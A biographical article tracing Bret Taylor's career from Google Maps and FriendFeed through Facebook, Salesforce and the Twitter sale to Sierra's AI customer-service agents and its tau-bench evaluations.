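# Bret Taylor: a career from Google Maps to chair of OpenAI

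## Stanford, Google Maps, FriendFeed and Facebook, 1998–2012

Bret Taylor (born 1980) is an American programmer, company founder and executive. He helped create Google Maps, ran the social website FriendFeed, and later became chief technology officer of Facebook, co-chief executive of the business-software company Salesforce and chair of Twitter's board. Since 2023 he has chaired the board of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and run Sierra, an AI company he co-founded. A chief technology officer is responsible for what a company's engineers build and how they build it. A chief executive runs the whole business. A board chair leads the board of directors, which appoints and oversees the chief executive but does not run the business day to day.

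### Stanford and a job at Google

Taylor arrived at Stanford in 1998 expecting to become a lawyer. According to Stanford Engineering's *Stanford friendships fed success of social networking innovator FriendFeed* (2009), an elective programming course changed his mind, and he left with a bachelor's degree in computer science (2002) and a master's (2003). In the Latent Space podcast interview *The AI Architect*, he recalled that dot-com companies bought pizza for the computer lab every day in his first years, and that the job fair was nearly deserted by the end of his studies.

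Taylor applied to two start-ups, VMware and Google. He picked Google largely because Marissa Mayer, whom he knew from teaching introductory programming at Stanford, was recruiting for it. Mayer hired him as an associate product manager, a junior job deciding what a product should do while engineers build it. He also wrote code, which is one reason the credit for Google Maps is hard to divide.

### From local search to Google Maps

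Mayer assigned him to local search, which handles queries about places, such as a restaurant's phone number or directions to it. Taylor described the early attempts in First Round Review's *Take on Your Competition with These Lessons from Google Maps*. Search by Location attached coordinates to every place mentioned in Google's existing web index and returned pages that matched both the query and the area. It was close to useless. A search for coffee near Menlo Park brought up Sun Microsystems, a computer maker headquartered there, because it had a programming language called Java. "It had zero users per day," Taylor told the news site Recode, in an interview excerpted in The Loop's *Two different stories about the founding of Google Maps* (2015).

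Google Local, the second attempt, combined a Yellow Pages directory with the web index, so that a search for a dish could find a restaurant serving it. Taylor thought its results were at least ten times better than those of Yahoo's directory, but hardly anyone noticed, because the page looked like Yahoo's and people used it only to look up a business's phone number by name.

The solution came from Expedition, a Windows program made by two Danish brothers, Lars and Jens Rasmussen. Taylor's team laid its local search results over Expedition's maps, and colleagues who tried it began zooming in on their own neighbourhoods and finding places they had never searched for. Google bought the brothers' company, Where 2 Technologies, in October 2004. It introduced Google Maps on 8 February 2005 as an experiment on its Labs site, with local search built in (Hicks, 2005, *Google Launches Maps with Local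 Ties*).

Users were slow to switch to Google Maps. Taylor says it still had less traffic than MapQuest, the leading map site, when he left Google in 2007. But Lars Rasmussen recalls in Atlassian's podcast episode *Finding the way to Google Maps* that the measurement firm Comscore ranked Google Maps first that same year.

### How the map worked in a browser

Older map sites drew each view to order. Rasmussen, Rasmussen and colleagues (2008), in *Digital mapping system*, one of Google's patents on the product, set out the routine. The user clicks an arrow, and the browser sends the boundaries of the new view to a server. The server pulls the map data out of a database, draws a picture and sends it back for display. Moving slightly east meant going through all of that again. Google Maps did the drawing ahead of time:

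1. Before anyone visits, Google's computers draw the map at each zoom level and divide it into small square pictures, or tiles.
2. When a user opens a view, a script running in the browser works out which tiles cover the window and requests them.
3. The script lays the tiles edge to edge in a grid slightly larger than the window, which hides the overhang.
4. As the user drags, the script slides the grid along with the mouse. It takes tiles that have gone off one side and reuses their slots on the other, with new pictures in them.
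5. The script requests other data, such as search results, in the background, so the user never has to wait for a whole new page.

The programmer Joel Webber worked out much of this from the outside within a day of the launch. Boing Boing's *How Google Maps works* (2005) quotes his finding that each tile measured 128 by 128 pixels. A window of 640 by 384 pixels therefore needs fifteen tiles when its edges line up with theirs. Dragging the map sideways by one tile's width requires only three new tiles, because the other twelve are already on the screen.

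Taylor recalled that Internet Explorer, then the dominant browser, would load only two images at once from the same web domain. His team therefore spread the map tile servers over some forty subdomains, which the browser treated as separate sites and loaded from in parallel. Microsoft's TerraServer site had already used tiling for satellite pictures, according to Google's patent, and O'Reilly, the technical publisher, noted that many of Google Maps' features had existed separately before Google combined them.

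### Who made Google Maps

Jens Rasmussen had the idea of drawing the tiles in advance, according to his brother, and the patents support this. *Generating and serving tiles in a digital mapping system* (2009), the patent for that technique, lists only the two brothers and their Where 2 colleague Stephen Ma as inventors. The broader *Digital mapping system* patent lists eight inventors, including Taylor and his Stanford friend Jim Norris.

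Accounts conflict over who got the map into a browser. Paul Buchheit, who created Gmail and later started a company with Taylor, told the podcast The Social Radars that Google bought a Windows program and then converted it for the web. Lars Rasmussen and Noel Gordon, two of the four members of Where 2, recall that Google wanted everything in the browser, so the team spent three weeks rebuilding the program there and showed the result to Google's co-founder Larry Page before the sale. Acquired's *Google Maps* (2019), a podcast history, gives the same order of events. Rasmussen and Gordon are the better witnesses, since they wrote the program while Buchheit was working on Gmail.

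After the sale, the team spent four months turning the three-week demonstration into a public service. Taylor was its first product manager during that time, and he describes himself as one of the main people who wrote its JavaScript, the code that runs in the browser. "Co-creator" is a fair description of his role. Business Insider's *The Man Who Created Google Maps And Facebook's 'Like' Button* overstates it, while Saïd Business School at Oxford understates it by calling Lars Rasmussen "Founder of Google Maps".

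The best-known story about Taylor's programming is that he rewrote Google Maps in a weekend. Buchheit says Taylor lost patience with slow, bloated code and replaced all the JavaScript by Monday, making it a third of the size and ten times as fast. Taylor calls the story "largely true" but says he rewrote only the front end, the part that runs in the browser. He did so after the launch, when additions such as satellite pictures had made the program slow and fragile. He also already knew every function, because he had written much of the old code.

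The old version sent data as XML, a wordy text format. Safari lacked Internet Explorer's tools for handling XML, so the team had to write its own. Taylor had the server send the data as JavaScript instead, in a format now called JSON, which the browser could read directly. He recalls that the whole program shrank about tenfold, to 20 kilobytes when compressed.

Some of this account can be checked. In *Google Maps and XSL*, Willison (2005) examined the site's traffic on launch day and found XSL, a language for transforming XML, so the old code was much as Taylor describes it. Taylor's chronology is less reliable. He places Safari support after the arrival of satellite pictures, which he dates to August 2005, but he announced Safari support on Google's blog in late February (Taylor, 2005). Buchheit was on leave for seven months of that year and may have the story second-hand. The two men's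 figures for the saving in size, a tenth and a third, cannot both be right, and both rest on memory. The evidence makes it believable that Taylor rewrote the browser code in a weekend, but he did not rewrite all of Google Maps in that time.

### FriendFeed

Taylor and Norris left Google in June 2007 for Benchmark Capital, a venture capital firm that hosted them while they looked for a company to start. They planned to build data-storage technology, but on the side they wrote software for sharing web pages they found in their research. The software interested Buchheit and Sanjeev Singh, another Gmail engineer, who were meeting them for weekly dinners. The four co-founded FriendFeed, with Taylor as chief executive, and opened it to the public in October 2007. Buchheit and Singh each invested $2 million the following February, and Benchmark added $1 million.

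By then, people's online activity was spread across YouTube, Twitter, Netflix, blogs and dozens of smaller sites. Many of these sites published feeds, which are files that list a user's latest items in a form other programs can read. FriendFeed's servers checked the feeds repeatedly, converted new items into a common format, and merged everything from the people a user followed into one stream, where friends could comment. Taylor told Stanford Engineering that he wanted to help people find things they were not looking for. He said that knowing Norris liked an article was worth far more than an algorithm's assessment of it.

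The stream also updated without the user reloading the page. The browser kept a request open, the server replied when something new arrived, and the browser then opened another request. A site that works this way has thousands of idle connections at any moment, and a conventional server that assigns a worker to each one soon runs out of memory. FriendFeed's engineers wrote their own web server, Tornado, which uses a single process to monitor all the connections and handles only those with data to send or receive. Facebook released Tornado as open-source software in September 2009.

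FriendFeed reached a million visitors a month with a dozen employees, and then growth stalled. Buchheit says this was because it was too similar to Facebook and Twitter, and that it did best when Twitter was broken. He says the founders rejected Facebook's first offer as far too low. Some weeks later he and Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, agreed on better terms during a Friday walk around Palo Alto. The founders signed that Sunday, and the companies announced the sale on Monday 10 August 2009. The price, usually rounded up to $50 million, was reportedly $47.5 million, including $32.5 million in Facebook stock.

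### The Like button

The dates rule out the common account that Facebook acquired its Like button along with FriendFeed. FriendFeed's date comes from The Next Web's *After 10 years the Like Button still gets a thumbs up* (2017). Facebook's side comes from a timeline by Andrew Bosworth, an engineer there. Speed (2015) retold the timeline in *A cursed project*, and Weiß (2010) quoted part of it in *Die Geschichte des Like-Buttons auf Facebook*.

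| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 July 2007 | Facebook staff discuss a one-click sign of approval and settle for now on the word "awesome" |
| 30 October 2007 | FriendFeed launches its Like button |
| November 2007 | Zuckerberg reviews Facebook's version, and work on it largely stops |
| December 2008 | A new Facebook team takes the project up again |
| 9 February 2009 | Facebook launches Like |
| 10 August 2009 | Facebook and FriendFeed announce the sale |

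Facebook's Like button was already six months old when the companies announced the deal. It is less clear whether Facebook copied the button, because FriendFeed had introduced one fifteen months before Facebook launched its own. VentureBeat (2009) compared the two a month before Facebook's launch, when a blogger spotted a "Like" link in one of Facebook's own videos, and Adweek's *Facebook's Like Feature Goes Live* called the finished feature identical to FriendFeed's.

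Bosworth counters that the idea predated FriendFeed's button and that, judging by his email archives, nobody at Facebook noticed the rival version. Buchheit agrees that Facebook had built an "Awesome" button by itself, but says it sat unused until FriendFeed's success with "Like" prompted Facebook to revive it. The two sides therefore differ only over the revival and the name. Bosworth says someone at Facebook proposed "like" a few months after July 2007, which could be before or after FriendFeed's launch.

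Facebook had a good internal reason to revive its like button successfully. Zuckerberg had feared that people would click it instead of commenting or sharing, but the data scientist Itamar Rosenn produced figures showing that likes led to more comments. Still, the lack of emails about FriendFeed's button is weak evidence that nobody at Facebook had noticed it. According to Buchheit, Facebook had been courting FriendFeed from early on, and by December 2008 FriendFeed's button had been public for over a year. It probably had some influence on Facebook's, though nobody has documented it.

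Taylor had a smaller part in inventing the Like button than his billing suggests. Founding Fuel's *The power of Like* credits him with building FriendFeed's button and Ana Muller with the word "like"; male colleagues had wanted "love". Liedtke (2025), in *The Like button almost didn’t make it onto Facebook*, traced the idea further back, through several websites and a thumbs-up sketch that Bob Goodson drew at the review site Yelp in 2005. Taylor's own company, Sierra, has a page on its site headlined *He saved OpenAI, invented the “Like” button, and built Google Maps*, but the text below more accurately credits him with "co-creating" the button.

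### Facebook's platform and the Senate

Taylor joined Facebook when it bought FriendFeed, and he became chief technology officer in June 2010. He had already been leading work on the company's platform, the services that outside sites and apps use to exchange data with Facebook. In April 2010 he and Zuckerberg presented two additions to the platform that extended Facebook well beyond its own site.

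The Graph API gave programmers a set of requests that their apps could make to Facebook. It treated Facebook as a network of objects, such as people, photos and events, joined by connections such as friendships and likes. Every object had an identifying number, and an app could request the object or its connections by putting that number in a web address. Private data required permission. The app sent the user to Facebook, which displayed the kinds of data the app wanted. If the user agreed, Facebook issued the app an access token, a string of characters that let it retrieve the data. Users could also give apps certain information about their friends without the friends' permission. Facebook began to end this access in 2014, after Taylor had left.

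Social plugins needed almost no programming. A newspaper could add a Like button by pasting a few lines of code into its pages, and Facebook's servers supplied the button directly to each reader's browser. Facebook recognised readers who were logged in and could show them which friends had liked the article, without telling the newspaper who those readers were. Because its servers supplied the button, Facebook also learned which page a logged-in reader was on, even if the reader never clicked the button.

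Four Democratic senators, including Charles Schumer, wrote to Zuckerberg that April asking Facebook to get users' consent before sharing their data with other sites. Their complaint covered "instant personalization", a companion feature that shared visitors' public Facebook information with a few partner sites unless the visitors opted out. The Electronic Privacy Information Center and other groups filed similar complaints with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection regulator. In May 2011 the security company Symantec reported that flawed apps had been leaking access tokens to advertisers and other outside firms.

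Taylor testified for Facebook on 19 May 2011 before a Senate Commerce subcommittee examining privacy on mobile phones. He told the senators that people on Facebook chose what to share and with whom, that apps had to ask before taking private data, and that privacy rules should leave room for new products. When Senator Jay Rockefeller pressed him about children, Taylor replied that Facebook barred anyone under 13 and closed their accounts when it found them, but his reply did not address how many it missed.

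That November, the Federal Trade Commission cast doubt on his account of user control by charging that Facebook had deceived its users. Among other things, it alleged that Facebook had assured users that apps could reach only the data they needed to operate, when apps could reach nearly all of a user's data. The charges dealt largely with practices from before the hearing. Facebook settled without admitting them and accepted outside privacy audits for twenty years. Taylor left to found the document-software company Quip, announcing his departure in June 2012, a month after Facebook's shares began trading.

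## Quip, Salesforce and the sale of Twitter, 2012–2023

### Quip

Taylor founded Quip in 2012 with Kevin Gibbs, another former Google engineer, and they opened it to the public in July 2013. It competed with Google Docs and let several people edit the same document or spreadsheet at once. A running list beside the page showed each change and comment as it came in. Taylor and Gibbs designed it for phones first, when most office software was still designed for use at a desk with a keyboard. They added chat rooms in 2015, the year they raised $30 million from investors led by Greylock Partners.

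Salesforce, which sells software for keeping track of customers, bought Quip in 2016 for $750 million, according to CX Today's *Bret Taylor Steps Down as Co-CEO at Salesforce*. That was nearly sixteen times what Facebook had reportedly paid for FriendFeed. Salesforce has since decided to close Quip, and customers cannot renew their subscriptions after 1 March 2027, according to Semjonova (2026) in *Salesforce Announces End of Life for Quip*. Salesforce is moving Quip's most common uses to its other products, including Slack, a workplace messaging service whose purchase Taylor led.

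### Rise at Salesforce

Taylor became Salesforce's chief product officer in 2017 and its president and chief operating officer in December 2019. The later role put him in charge of daily operations as well as products. He led work on Customer 360, a system that combines the records a client's sales, marketing and support teams keep on each customer. He also started a programme for associate product managers, the junior job Mayer had first hired him for at Google.

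Salesforce completed its $27.7 billion purchase of Slack in 2021. It was the largest acquisition in the company's history, according to *Salesforce Co-CEO Bret Taylor Steps Down* (2022). On 30 November 2021 Salesforce made Taylor co-chief executive alongside its co-founder, Marc Benioff. Benioff had shared the job once before, with Keith Block, for 18 months.

Twitter had made Taylor its board chair the day before, when co-founder Jack Dorsey resigned as chief executive and Parag Agrawal replaced him. Taylor had been a Twitter director since July 2016. He therefore took on demanding jobs at two public companies in the same week. Two months later Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, began buying Twitter shares.

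### Musk's stake and the offer of a board seat

Musk held about 5% of Twitter by 14 March 2022, according to the *Verified Complaint* (2022) in Twitter's later lawsuit against him. Federal rules required him to disclose the stake by 24 March. He kept buying and did not disclose it until 4 April, when he had more than 9% and was the largest shareholder.

Musk had already told Taylor and Agrawal in late March that he was considering joining the board, buying the whole company, or starting a competitor. Taylor worked hard to get him onto the board. The evidence for this is a set of Musk's text messages that became public during the lawsuit. The programmer Dan Luu, who transcribed them, noted that parts of some conversations are missing. The messages also don't capture phone calls, so they give only a partial view of what Taylor did.

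Taylor introduced himself to Musk by text on 27 March. Four days later he changed his flight from New York to have dinner with Musk and Agrawal at a house near San Jose airport. Dorsey told Musk that the board had previously rejected him as a director because it was "super risk averse". On 3 April the directors offered Musk a seat on condition that he hold no more than 14.9% of the shares. Musk declined the next day, saying he was too busy, and then accepted a revised agreement. "I am excited to work with you and grateful this worked out," Taylor wrote.

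The arrangement collapsed on 9 April. Agrawal told Musk that his public posts asking whether Twitter was dying were not helping, and Musk replied that he would not join the board and would make an offer for the company. When Taylor asked what had happened, Musk told him that talking to Agrawal would not fix Twitter, according to the messages in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk's Twitter texts*. He added that removing fake accounts would "make the numbers look terrible", so Twitter should do it as a private company. Taylor asked for ten minutes to understand "the sudden pivot", but Musk was about to board a flight and postponed the conversation until the next day. Three months later, Twitter's lawyers quoted the message about fake accounts against Musk.

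### The bid and the poison pill

On 13 April Musk texted Taylor that an offer letter was on its way. Musk offered $54.20 in cash for each share, 38% above the price just before he disclosed his stake. He called the offer his "best and final" and said he would reconsider his shareholding if the board refused. The board set up a committee of three directors, Taylor, Martha Lane Fox and Patrick Pichette, to assess the bid, oversee negotiations and look for alternatives.

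On 15 April, the board then adopted a shareholder rights plan, commonly called a poison pill, to defend against a hostile tender offer, in which a buyer bypasses the directors and offers to buy shares directly from their owners. If any investor passed 15% of Twitter's stock without the board's approval, every other shareholder could buy new shares at a large discount. For example, if a buyer holds 15 shares out of 100 and the other holders double their 85 shares to 170, the buyer then has 15 out of 185, or about 8%, and needs many more shares to gain control. The threat of this normally keeps buyers below the limit, so anyone who wants the company has to negotiate with its directors.

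A board with a poison pill can still agree to a sale, and Taylor kept the conversation with Musk open. He texted Musk on 17 April that the board was "seriously reviewing" the proposal and would respond in line with its fiduciary duties, the directors' legal duties to the company and its shareholders. The board first wanted to know whether Musk could pay. By 21 April he had $46.5 billion in funding commitments, according to Farrell Fritz's *Inside the Merger Agreement between Elon Musk and Twitter* (2022), and he dropped his earlier conditions about financing and inspecting the business.

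Two days later Musk asked to talk. Taylor proposed a call that would include a banker from Goldman Sachs, one of Twitter's advisers, and spoke to him at the committee's direction. Musk repeated that the price was final and threatened again to take the offer to shareholders. His lawyers sent a draft agreement on 24 April, and the two sides negotiated through the night. Several of the terms in the final version mattered later:

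- Musk could not withdraw because his financing fell through or because he wanted to inspect the business first.
- A buyer can normally withdraw if the company suffers serious lasting damage. The agreement excluded falls in the stock market, missed forecasts and the effects of Musk's own remarks from that exception.
- Twitter could ask a court to make Musk complete the purchase, provided that his lenders were ready to pay their share. The clause bound Musk personally as well as the companies he had set up to do the buying.

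The agreement also required Musk to pay a $1 billion fee if the purchase failed in some circumstances. Without Twitter's right to seek a court order forcing him to complete the purchase, he might have been able to abandon it by paying that fee.

The board unanimously approved the $44 billion sale on 25 April, twelve days after the bid. Taylor called its review a "thoughtful and comprehensive process" (S&P Global, 2022) and texted Musk that he was "here to make this successful in any way I can". His roles at Twitter and Salesforce overlapped awkwardly when Benioff, his co-chief executive at Salesforce, texted Musk two days after the signing to suggest a future for Twitter as a "conversational OS". Musk replied that he did not own Twitter yet.

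### Musk tries to withdraw

Technology shares fell in the weeks after the signing, including the Tesla shares Musk was selling to raise the money. On 13 May he announced that the purchase was "on hold" until Twitter proved that fake accounts made up less than 5% of its users. Twitter had published that estimate for years, warning that it involved judgement and might be too low. Its reviewers checked about 9,000 accounts by hand each quarter. Musk said the true figure was at least 20% and demanded more and more data, much of which Twitter supplied.

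On 8 July Musk's lawyers sent a letter ending the agreement. They accused Twitter of withholding information, misstating the number of fake accounts, and dismissing or losing staff in ways the agreement forbade. In its lawsuit, Twitter called all three claims pretexts. It pointed out that Musk had agreed to buy the company without inspecting the business, and that days after signing he had told Taylor in a message that headcount was his "biggest concern".

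The texts contain less about Taylor during these months. On 4 May Musk complained to his banker that he had heard nothing from Taylor, "not even an interest in talking". That is only Musk's account, and by then Taylor may have had reason to leave the talking to Twitter's lawyers and managers. When Musk withdrew, Taylor quickly posted publicly that the board was committed to closing "on the price and terms agreed upon with Mr. Musk" and planned to sue. Twitter (2022) included the post in a filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator.

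Twitter sued on 12 July in the Delaware Court of Chancery, where judges decide business disputes without juries. It asked for specific performance, an order to complete the deal. Courts more often order compensation for a broken contract, but money would have been a poor substitute here. Twitter's shares closed that day at $34.06 (Feeley, 2022), so the agreed price was 59% above the market price.

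Musk's old messages to Taylor weakened his complaint about fake accounts, because they showed that he had known about the problem and given it as a reason to buy. Ann Lipton, a business law scholar at Tulane University, called some of the messages "fairly damning" in Michigan Public's *Texts released ahead of Twitter trial show Elon Musk assembling the deal* (2022), though she noted that Twitter had already made the worst of them public. Musk's lawyers told the court that Twitter had no good reason to rush a $44 billion case to trial in two months, according to the filing reproduced in Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Twitter vs. Musk* (2022).

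Twitter was likely, but not certain, to win. An expert quoted in MarketBeat's *Twitter, Musk and the Delaware Chancery Court* (2022) thought that Twitter had the stronger case but that a judge might award it only the fee. Judges had forced buyers to complete deals before. In 2001 one made the poultry company Tyson complete its $3.2 billion purchase of the meatpacker IBP, and in 2021 the Court of Chancery made the private equity firm Kohlberg complete a purchase it had tried to abandon. Both deals were much smaller than Musk's.

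On 4 October, about two weeks before the trial was due to start, Musk said he would buy Twitter at the original price, so the court never had to decide the case. The sale closed on 27 October. Musk immediately dismissed Agrawal and other executives and dissolved the board, which ended Taylor's time as chair. Taylor later faced Musk in litigation again as chair of OpenAI.

The result was excellent for shareholders. The board secured the full price Musk had promised in April, even though the market had since fallen and given him a strong reason to demand a discount. The specific performance clause, which Twitter's negotiators had obtained in a single night, was central to that outcome.

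### The argument over the board's duty

Much of the criticism of Taylor's board is that it did not do enough to protect Twitter's employees and public commitments in the sale. Bebchuk, Kastiel and Toniolo (2023), in *How Twitter Pushed Stakeholders under the Bus*, calculated that shareholders other than Musk gained more than $10 billion over the earlier market price. Twitter's directors and executives also gained personally. The three law scholars found that Twitter obtained no extra severance pay for employees whom Musk might dismiss, and did not seek even an informal promise that he would keep its rules on hateful posts or election misinformation, or its other public commitments. Musk laid off about half of the workforce soon after he took over.

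They treat Twitter's leaders as a group and do not try to measure Taylor's influence, but they think it reasonable to suppose that the three committee members had more influence than the other outside directors. As both chair and committee member, Taylor bears at least a full share of responsibility for what the board chose to bargain over.

The usual defence is that Delaware law, which governed Twitter, gave the directors little choice. It allows directors to help employees or users when doing so also benefits shareholders. That benefit is easy to argue when a company isn't being sold, because unhappy staff and departing users eventually hurt the share price. But in a cash sale, shareholders take their money and gain nothing if the company later treats its staff and users well. The Delaware Supreme Court's *Revlon* decision of 1986 therefore requires directors who have decided to sell a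 company to seek the best price for its shareholders.

JD Supra's *The Horror! The Horror!* makes this defence with some sarcasm, and notes that the critics do not accuse the directors of breaching their duties. Other experts in Hinks (2023), *Threat to stakeholder governance from Twitter sale ‘overstated’*, similarly argue that employees and the public will come second as long as the law puts shareholders first.

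Bebchuk and colleagues answer that this defence gets the timing wrong. Until the board signed, Delaware law allowed it to refuse Musk and keep the poison pill on the grounds that the price was too low or that he threatened the company's culture. It could have made better severance terms a condition of signing, or offered Musk something in exchange for them, such as a lower price if technology shares fell sharply before closing. A rival bidder might in theory have upset such a bargain by offering shareholders the same price without the concessions to staff, but nobody else was willing to pay that much.

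This answer is convincing on the law but understates what the board risked. Musk had said that he would not raise his price and might sell his shares if the board refused his offer, and such a sale would probably have driven the share price down. A demand for severance pay might have cost shareholders nothing or ended the deal, but nobody tested this.

The board did give employees some thought. Twitter said in its complaint that it had asked Musk during the negotiations to approve a broad plan for retaining staff, and that his team put the question off because time was short. It asked again in June for two narrower programmes, and he refused. These plans were meant to keep valued people from leaving before and after the sale, so they also served the business, and they would have done little for anyone Musk wanted to dismiss. But they show that staff came up in the talks and that the board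 signed without settling the matter.

It is harder to say what the directors should have done for Twitter as a public forum. Users disagreed about its rules, and many of Musk's supporters wanted him to buy it so that he would loosen them. JD Supra's *Decisions, Decisions* says it is easy to state that directors should serve everyone a company affects, but very hard to define how. Bebchuk and colleagues do not judge whether Musk's changes were good or bad. They do not expect other boards to behave differently, and conclude that people who want to protect employees or the public should look to laws and regulations instead of directors' promises.

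Twitter was an ordinary corporation, and its charter contained no purpose that the directors had to weigh against the sale price. Directors of a public benefit corporation must balance such a purpose against shareholders' returns. Taylor's board did well at what the law rewards in an ordinary corporation. But it had more freedom to protect employees than its defenders acknowledge, and it made little use of that freedom.

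### Leaving Salesforce

The fight over Twitter lasted for most of Taylor's only year as co-chief executive of Salesforce. On 30 November 2022, exactly a year after promoting him, Salesforce (2022) announced that he would leave the post on 31 January 2023. Taylor said he had decided "after a lot of reflection" to return to his "entrepreneurial roots". Benioff called the decision "bittersweet" in the announcement. He told financial analysts that day that Salesforce had to let Taylor leave, and added, "I understand, but I don't like it."

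Few people seem to have expected Taylor's resignation as co-CEO. Robison (2022) described the shock inside the company in *Salesforce insiders ‘shocked’ as co-CEO Bret Taylor abruptly resigns*, and SiliconANGLE's *That was quick* (2022) cited reports that Benioff was surprised too. Investors had assumed that Taylor would stay for years. Steve Koenig, an analyst at SMBC Nikko Securities, said the departure raised questions about why Taylor was leaving and who would run operations.

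Salesforce was also under pressure from investors. The activist fund Starboard Value had announced a stake in October and criticised the company's balance of growth and profit. On the day of Taylor's announcement, Salesforce reported a 14% rise in revenue and a record operating margin by its own adjusted measure. The timing alone does not show that investors caused his exit, and Benioff's surprise, if reported accurately, is evidence that he did not push Taylor out. In February 2023 Taylor founded Sierra with Clay Bavor, a former Google executive, which fits his stated reason for leaving.

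## Sierra and the business of AI agents, 2023–2026

Clay Bavor, Taylor's co-founder, had spent 18 years at Google, where he led Google Labs and its work on virtual reality, according to Sequoia Capital's *Sierra Co-Founder Clay Bavor on Making Customer-Facing AI Agents Delightful*. They launched Sierra publicly in February 2024, a year after founding it, with $110 million from Sequoia and Benchmark, which had hosted Taylor before he started FriendFeed. Sierra sells AI agents that deal with a company's customers by phone and message. An AI agent is software built on a language model that answers questions and carries out tasks such as changing an order.

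### How an agent handles a request

At the launch, Taylor described the agent Sierra had built for the footwear company OluKai in *Bret Taylor, Tech's Consummate Team Player, Unveils A New AI Startup*. He used an example similar to a customer messaging a shoe shop to exchange a pair for a larger size.

Sierra's software first splits the request into smaller jobs and sends each to a suitable language model. According to Sierra's *Constellation of models*, more than 15 models are available. Some come from leading AI labs, some are free to download, and some are Sierra's own. A fast model can look up the order; speed matters most on the phone, where a pause sounds unnatural. Another can read a long returns policy without missing details, and a third can word the reply in the shop's style. According to the software company ZenML, 10 to 15 models may contribute to a single turn of the conversation.

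The shop writes its rules as procedures in ordinary language. It might allow exchanges only after delivery. To apply that rule, the agent calls tools, which are functions that read or change records in the shop's systems. One tool finds the order and its delivery status, and another registers the exchange once the customer has agreed.

Other models, which Sierra calls supervisors, check the agent's work against the shop's rules. This catches some errors, but supervisors are also language models and can make mistakes. If one supplier's models slow down or stop responding, the software switches to equivalent models from another.

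Some requests need a person. Sierra's description of its architecture doesn't mention handing customers over to one, but τ-bench, the company's public test for service agents, includes a tool that does this.

### Paying for results

Business software companies usually charge per seat, or for each employee with a login. Companies that sell access to language models usually charge by the token, a fragment of text that a model reads or writes. Sierra charges for outcomes, such as a solved problem, a paid insurance claim or a subscriber who decides to stay. Taylor and Bavor argued in Sierra's *Series F (Building the digital front door)* (2026) that this aligns the company's interests with its clients'.

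The argument has some merit. A company that charges per seat loses revenue when its software lets a client employ fewer service staff, and one that charges for use earns more from a long, muddled conversation than from a short one. Under its own pricing, Sierra bears the cost of failed conversations. Success is hard to define, however, because a customer who gives up and closes the chat can look much like one who got an answer. Sierra and the client have to agree in advance on how to tell them apart.

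Although Sierra uses outcome pricing, Taylor said in Sources' *Sierra's revenue flex*, a November 2025 interview, that customers sign for at least 12 months and that Sierra bills them annually up front. Presumably they commit to a yearly sum and count outcomes against it.

### τ-bench

In June 2024, Sierra published *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for AI agents set in an invented shop and an invented airline, each with a database, a set of tools and a written policy. A language model plays the customer and follows instructions that the agent cannot see. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for cheaper versions. The shop's rules allow only the return or the exchange, so the agent has to explain how much each would save and carry out the better one.

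When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the single correct result and checks that the agent told the customer the required facts. This method is quick and needs no human judge, but Yao and colleagues acknowledged that it can pass an agent that broke the rules, for example by processing a return before the customer confirmed it.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, did best, completing 61.2% of the shop's tasks and 35.2% of the airline's. When the researchers removed the written policy from its instructions, its score for the shop fell by only 4.4 percentage points, so it had probably been relying on common sense there. Its score for the airline, whose baggage and cancellation rules are harder to guess, fell from 33.2% to 10.8%.

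An average score can hide inconsistency, which matters to a company that handles the same request thousands of times. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all of k separate tries at a task, averaged over the tasks. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time, independently on each try, has about a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of succeeding on all eight tries. The same agent would score almost 100% on an older measure, pass@k, which is the chance that at least one try succeeds. That measure suits programmers, who can test several answers and keep one that works.

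GPT-4o's pass^8 for the shop was under 25%. If every task had been equally hard for it, its 61.2% success rate would have given a pass^8 of about 2%. If it had always solved some tasks and never solved the others, its pass^8 would also have been 61.2%. The actual result lies between these, so GPT-4o was dependable on some tasks and erratic on many others.

Scores have risen a lot since then. In *J-tau*, Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026) ran recent models on an updated version of the English test in October 2026. After they corrected a scoring error, the best results were about 87% for the airline, 89% for the shop and 98.5% for a newer set of tasks about faulty phones. The tasks and the simulated customer have changed since 2024, so these scores are only roughly comparable with GPT-4o's. They are also averages over three tries, so they don't show how often a model would succeed eight times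 in a row.

The strongest models may have little room left to improve on the airline and shop tasks, because Yano and colleagues found that about 10% of those tasks were faulty. In some, the customer had several payment cards and no instruction about which to use, so the agent had to guess. The test had also discarded tries in which the agent repeatedly sent an empty reply, a scoring error that mattered most for weak models. One small model's airline score fell from 93.3% to 28.7% when the researchers counted those tries as failures.

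The simulated customers are another limitation. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) measured how their behaviour differed from that of real people on 165 τ-bench tasks.

Sierra has responded to rising scores with harder tests. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) added a bank whose rules are spread over roughly 700 linked documents, and *τ-Voice* (2026) tests agents that speak. In September 2026, *τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) had AI systems build a service agent from a company's handbooks, emails and call transcripts. In some tasks they could also question a simulated client. Agents built by the best system, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, passed 23.9% of the trials. Agents that an expert built with a model's help passed 82.2%, but the expert already knew the rules the AI systems had to find.

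The AI systems mostly searched the documents for keywords instead of reading them, and they rarely asked the client questions. When only the client knew some of the rules, systems that asked no questions averaged 0.16 out of 1, while those that asked at least four averaged 0.50. The findings are relevant to Sierra, which sells Ghostwriter, a tool that builds agents for clients. The researchers did not test Ghostwriter, but their results suggest that human expertise is still a large part of what Sierra's clients pay for.

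### Growth

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| By February 2024 | Raises $110 million at a valuation of nearly $1 billion |
| October 2024 | Raises $175 million at $4.5 billion |
| September 2025 | Raises $350 million at $10 billion |
| November 2025 | Annual recurring revenue reaches $100 million |
| February 2026 | Annual recurring revenue passes $150 million |
| May 2026 | Raises $950 million at $15.8 billion |
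| October 2026 | Annual recurring revenue passes $400 million |
| November 2026 | Announces a $1.75 billion round at $30 billion |

The research firm Sacra compiled the funding rounds up to May 2026, and Sierra announced the November round itself. All the revenue figures in the table come from Sierra. In *Bret Taylor*, a list of his posts, Sierra also reports adding more than $150 million in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the entire previous year.

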